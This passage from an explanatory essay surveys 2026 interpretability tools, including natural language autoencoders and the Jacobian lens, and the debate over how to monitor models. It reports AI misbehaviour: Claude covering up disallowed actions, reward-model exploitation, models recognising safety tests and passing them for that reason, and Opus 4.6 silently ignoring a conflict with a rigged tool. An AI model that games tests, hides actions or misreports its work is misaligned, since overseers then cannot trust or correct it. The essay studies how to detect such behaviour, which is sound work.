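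One of Anthropic's reasons is that a model's written reasoning may stop being a reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, the method that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro will work less often. Lindsey also notes that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Developers need to find out why, and to predict how training will affect later models.

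### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one of the tools that Anthropic now uses in safety audits. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a few paragraphs of text.

It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and outputs an activation $\hat h(z)$. Training minimises the average error,

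$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2.$$

Each training step has three parts:

1. The verbaliser writes descriptions of a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation, which gives an error.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with small errors, while ordinary gradient descent improves the reconstructor.

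The loss doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and add a KL penalty to keep the verbaliser from drifting too far. After the training on summaries, the descriptions account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affects the reconstruction, so the descriptions probably don't rely on a hidden code.

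Editing a description can change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote its rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the residual stream. The intervention worked about half the time, and the most common new rhymes were "mouse" and "house".

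The tool has also helped researchers find faults in training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led them to training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in reward models, which gave it dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

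The improvement is large, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The agent also benefited from earlier work, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on the layer where a previous study had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained one on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the motive. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

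Anthropic also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it. The descriptions contained such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. As expected, the signs generally became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic. The percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure how often the model recognises a test, because they depend on how many positions the researchers sampled. A transcript counted if the description at any one of 50 positions mentioned a test.

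Descriptions often contain false details. For a passage on Korean history, one named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme, and claims that recur at several positions, are more reliable. Readers can check claims about a passage against its text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. The verbaliser is a whole language model, so it could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

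The descriptions don't reveal algorithms either. In one test, a rigged calculation tool returned 492, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. Researchers needed an attribution graph to confirm that this earlier result had influenced the final answer more than the tool's output had. The descriptions also take hundreds of tokens for each activation, which rules out reading every position in a long transcript.

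### The Jacobian lens

Some tools read words from the residual stream without a second language model. The oldest, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer. It gives poor results in earlier layers, which represent information differently from the last one. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this difference:

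$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts. The output matrix $W_U$, after the usual rescaling, then scores every token in the vocabulary.

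The average shows which words a direction generally makes the model more likely to say. Suppose a push in one direction raises the logit for "fake" by 2, 3 and 4 in three contexts. The average is 3, so the lens links this direction to "fake". If a push in another direction raises the logit for "Paris" by 6 in one context and lowers it by 3 in the other two, the average is zero, so the lens does not link that direction to "Paris".

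When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During safety tests it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model could behave harmfully in ways it otherwise had not, so the directions influence behaviour at least in these cases.

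The basic lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The "Paris" example also shows that it could miss a link that matters only in a rare context, which is where a hidden behaviour might appear. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, stresses that the space the lens describes only approximates the one the model uses for reasoning. The lens also doesn't show which components wrote a concept into the stream or what later layers do with it.

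In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They had found that very noisy derivatives at some positions spoil the average. They group each layer's activations into clusters, calculate an average derivative for each cluster, and combine these averages using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. They also compute the derivatives differently and filter out spurious words. In their tests, the new lens showed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary. There are now many such lenses, and mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing them.

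### Fixes that work for unknown reasons

A few days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue. With a proper debugger, programmers see much more at once and often discover assumptions they hadn't noticed were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when outward behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming.

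Gao also argues that developers who don't understand why a safety method works can't tell which changes to a model will break it. Similarly, when people fix software by switching settings on and off until it works, the fix can fail at any time because nobody knows why it worked. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

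Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks measurable feedback. Researchers can replace activations with the values an explanation predicts, or ablate everything outside a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise. GPT-2's name circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and left out the MLPs. In the transformers OpenAI trained with mostly zero weights, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI trained these models to be simple, but Gao expects that the methods can be extended to existing models.

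In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that complete understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer. The reader then asked how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one if strong but imperfect evidence is enough. Another commenter replied that the ambitious programme could achieve more, because developers who understand the cause of a warning sign can correct that cause, while training a model against the sign encourages the model to hide it.

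The programmes overlap more than their names suggest, since the DeepMind team accepts a correct prediction about a new intervention as a proxy task. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that, in practice, research survives by scoring above a baseline rather than by producing understanding.

The main disagreement is whether partial explanations can be trusted on new inputs. The bracket experiments gave mixed evidence. Ablation results on familiar strings poorly predicted those on unfamiliar ones, which supports Gao's worry, but the heads that people could interpret gave no better predictions than general attention statistics. The DeepMind team had expected its sparse autoencoder classifiers to be more robust on new inputs, but they mostly weren't.

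In a fair test, researchers would choose a set of monitoring tools now and apply them, unchanged, to later models and unfamiliar tasks. Researchers with a mechanistic account would predict which tools would fail and where. If their predictions are more accurate than those of people who have seen only ordinary test results, that is a strong reason to pursue deeper understanding. If the simple tools keep working, or ordinary tests reveal their failures in time, the safety argument for complete understanding becomes much weaker.

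### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues for theory using a fuller version of the steam-engine comparison that appears in *You Are What You Eat*. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron, and called for research into how pressure and temperature affect engines. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases followed decades later.

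Hoogland thinks AI is at the same stage as the committee, with guardrails as the safety valves and tests for dangerous capabilities as the pressure tests. Hoogland wants a theory of how data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure produces behaviour, starting from singular learning theory. Data matter most in this view, because current alignment methods are ordinary training methods with different data.

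The history also supports building tools, because the committee could recommend valves and pressure tests without waiting for thermodynamics. But testing is less reliable for AI. A boiler behaves the same at a given pressure whether or not it is being tested, whereas Sonnet 4.5 passed its safety tests largely because it recognised them as tests. This makes it more important to look inside models or to have a theory of what training produces, but it doesn't mean we will have a theory sooner.

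The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The team answers that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that researchers can check along the way. Learning mechanics has already provided some of these steps, though mostly for training networks rather than explaining what they learned.

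Theory would be developing fast enough to be useful if it could predict, before training, how a language model would behave on an unfamiliar kind of input, and if developers could use that prediction to choose better training data than they could with simpler methods. The patterning experiment on a reward model has come closest, but patterning did not clearly outperform the strongest competing method. If theories still mostly explain known results after several more generations of models, people who need safer systems soon should rely more on tools.

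### Research by AI agents

Arguments about time and cost assume that people do most of the work, but AI agents are doing more of it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough to hand over to agents. Agents also wrote and tested the neuron descriptions in the Goodfire study, and one searched for Haiku's hidden motive.

In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes reading the Jacobian lens paper and discussing questions about it with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The model then ran six experiments on open models almost autonomously, examining, among other things, when the structure forms during training and whether it transfers between models. Elie, who isn't an expert in the subject, would never have had time to run them by hand, but warns that the design might not make sense to an expert.

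Cheaper experiments help the pragmatic programme immediately, because a proxy task already has a score that an agent can try to improve. Complete understanding also requires someone to check the explanations, and an agent can produce plausible ones faster than people can test them. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), published at the University of Oxford, aims to make models easier to question and edit in ordinary language, but cautions that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of what happens inside it. Researchers still need evidence from the network itself to check that account.

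ARC's standard in "AlgZoo" avoids much of this problem, because a computer can check an accuracy deduced from the weights against the true one. The 432-parameter network that ARC couldn't explain would be a good first test for agents. Complete understanding would look far more realistic if agents met the standard there and then on much larger networks at an affordable cost. If they produced thousands of readable descriptions but still couldn't deduce the small network's accuracy, automation would have made tools cheaper without bringing complete understanding much closer.
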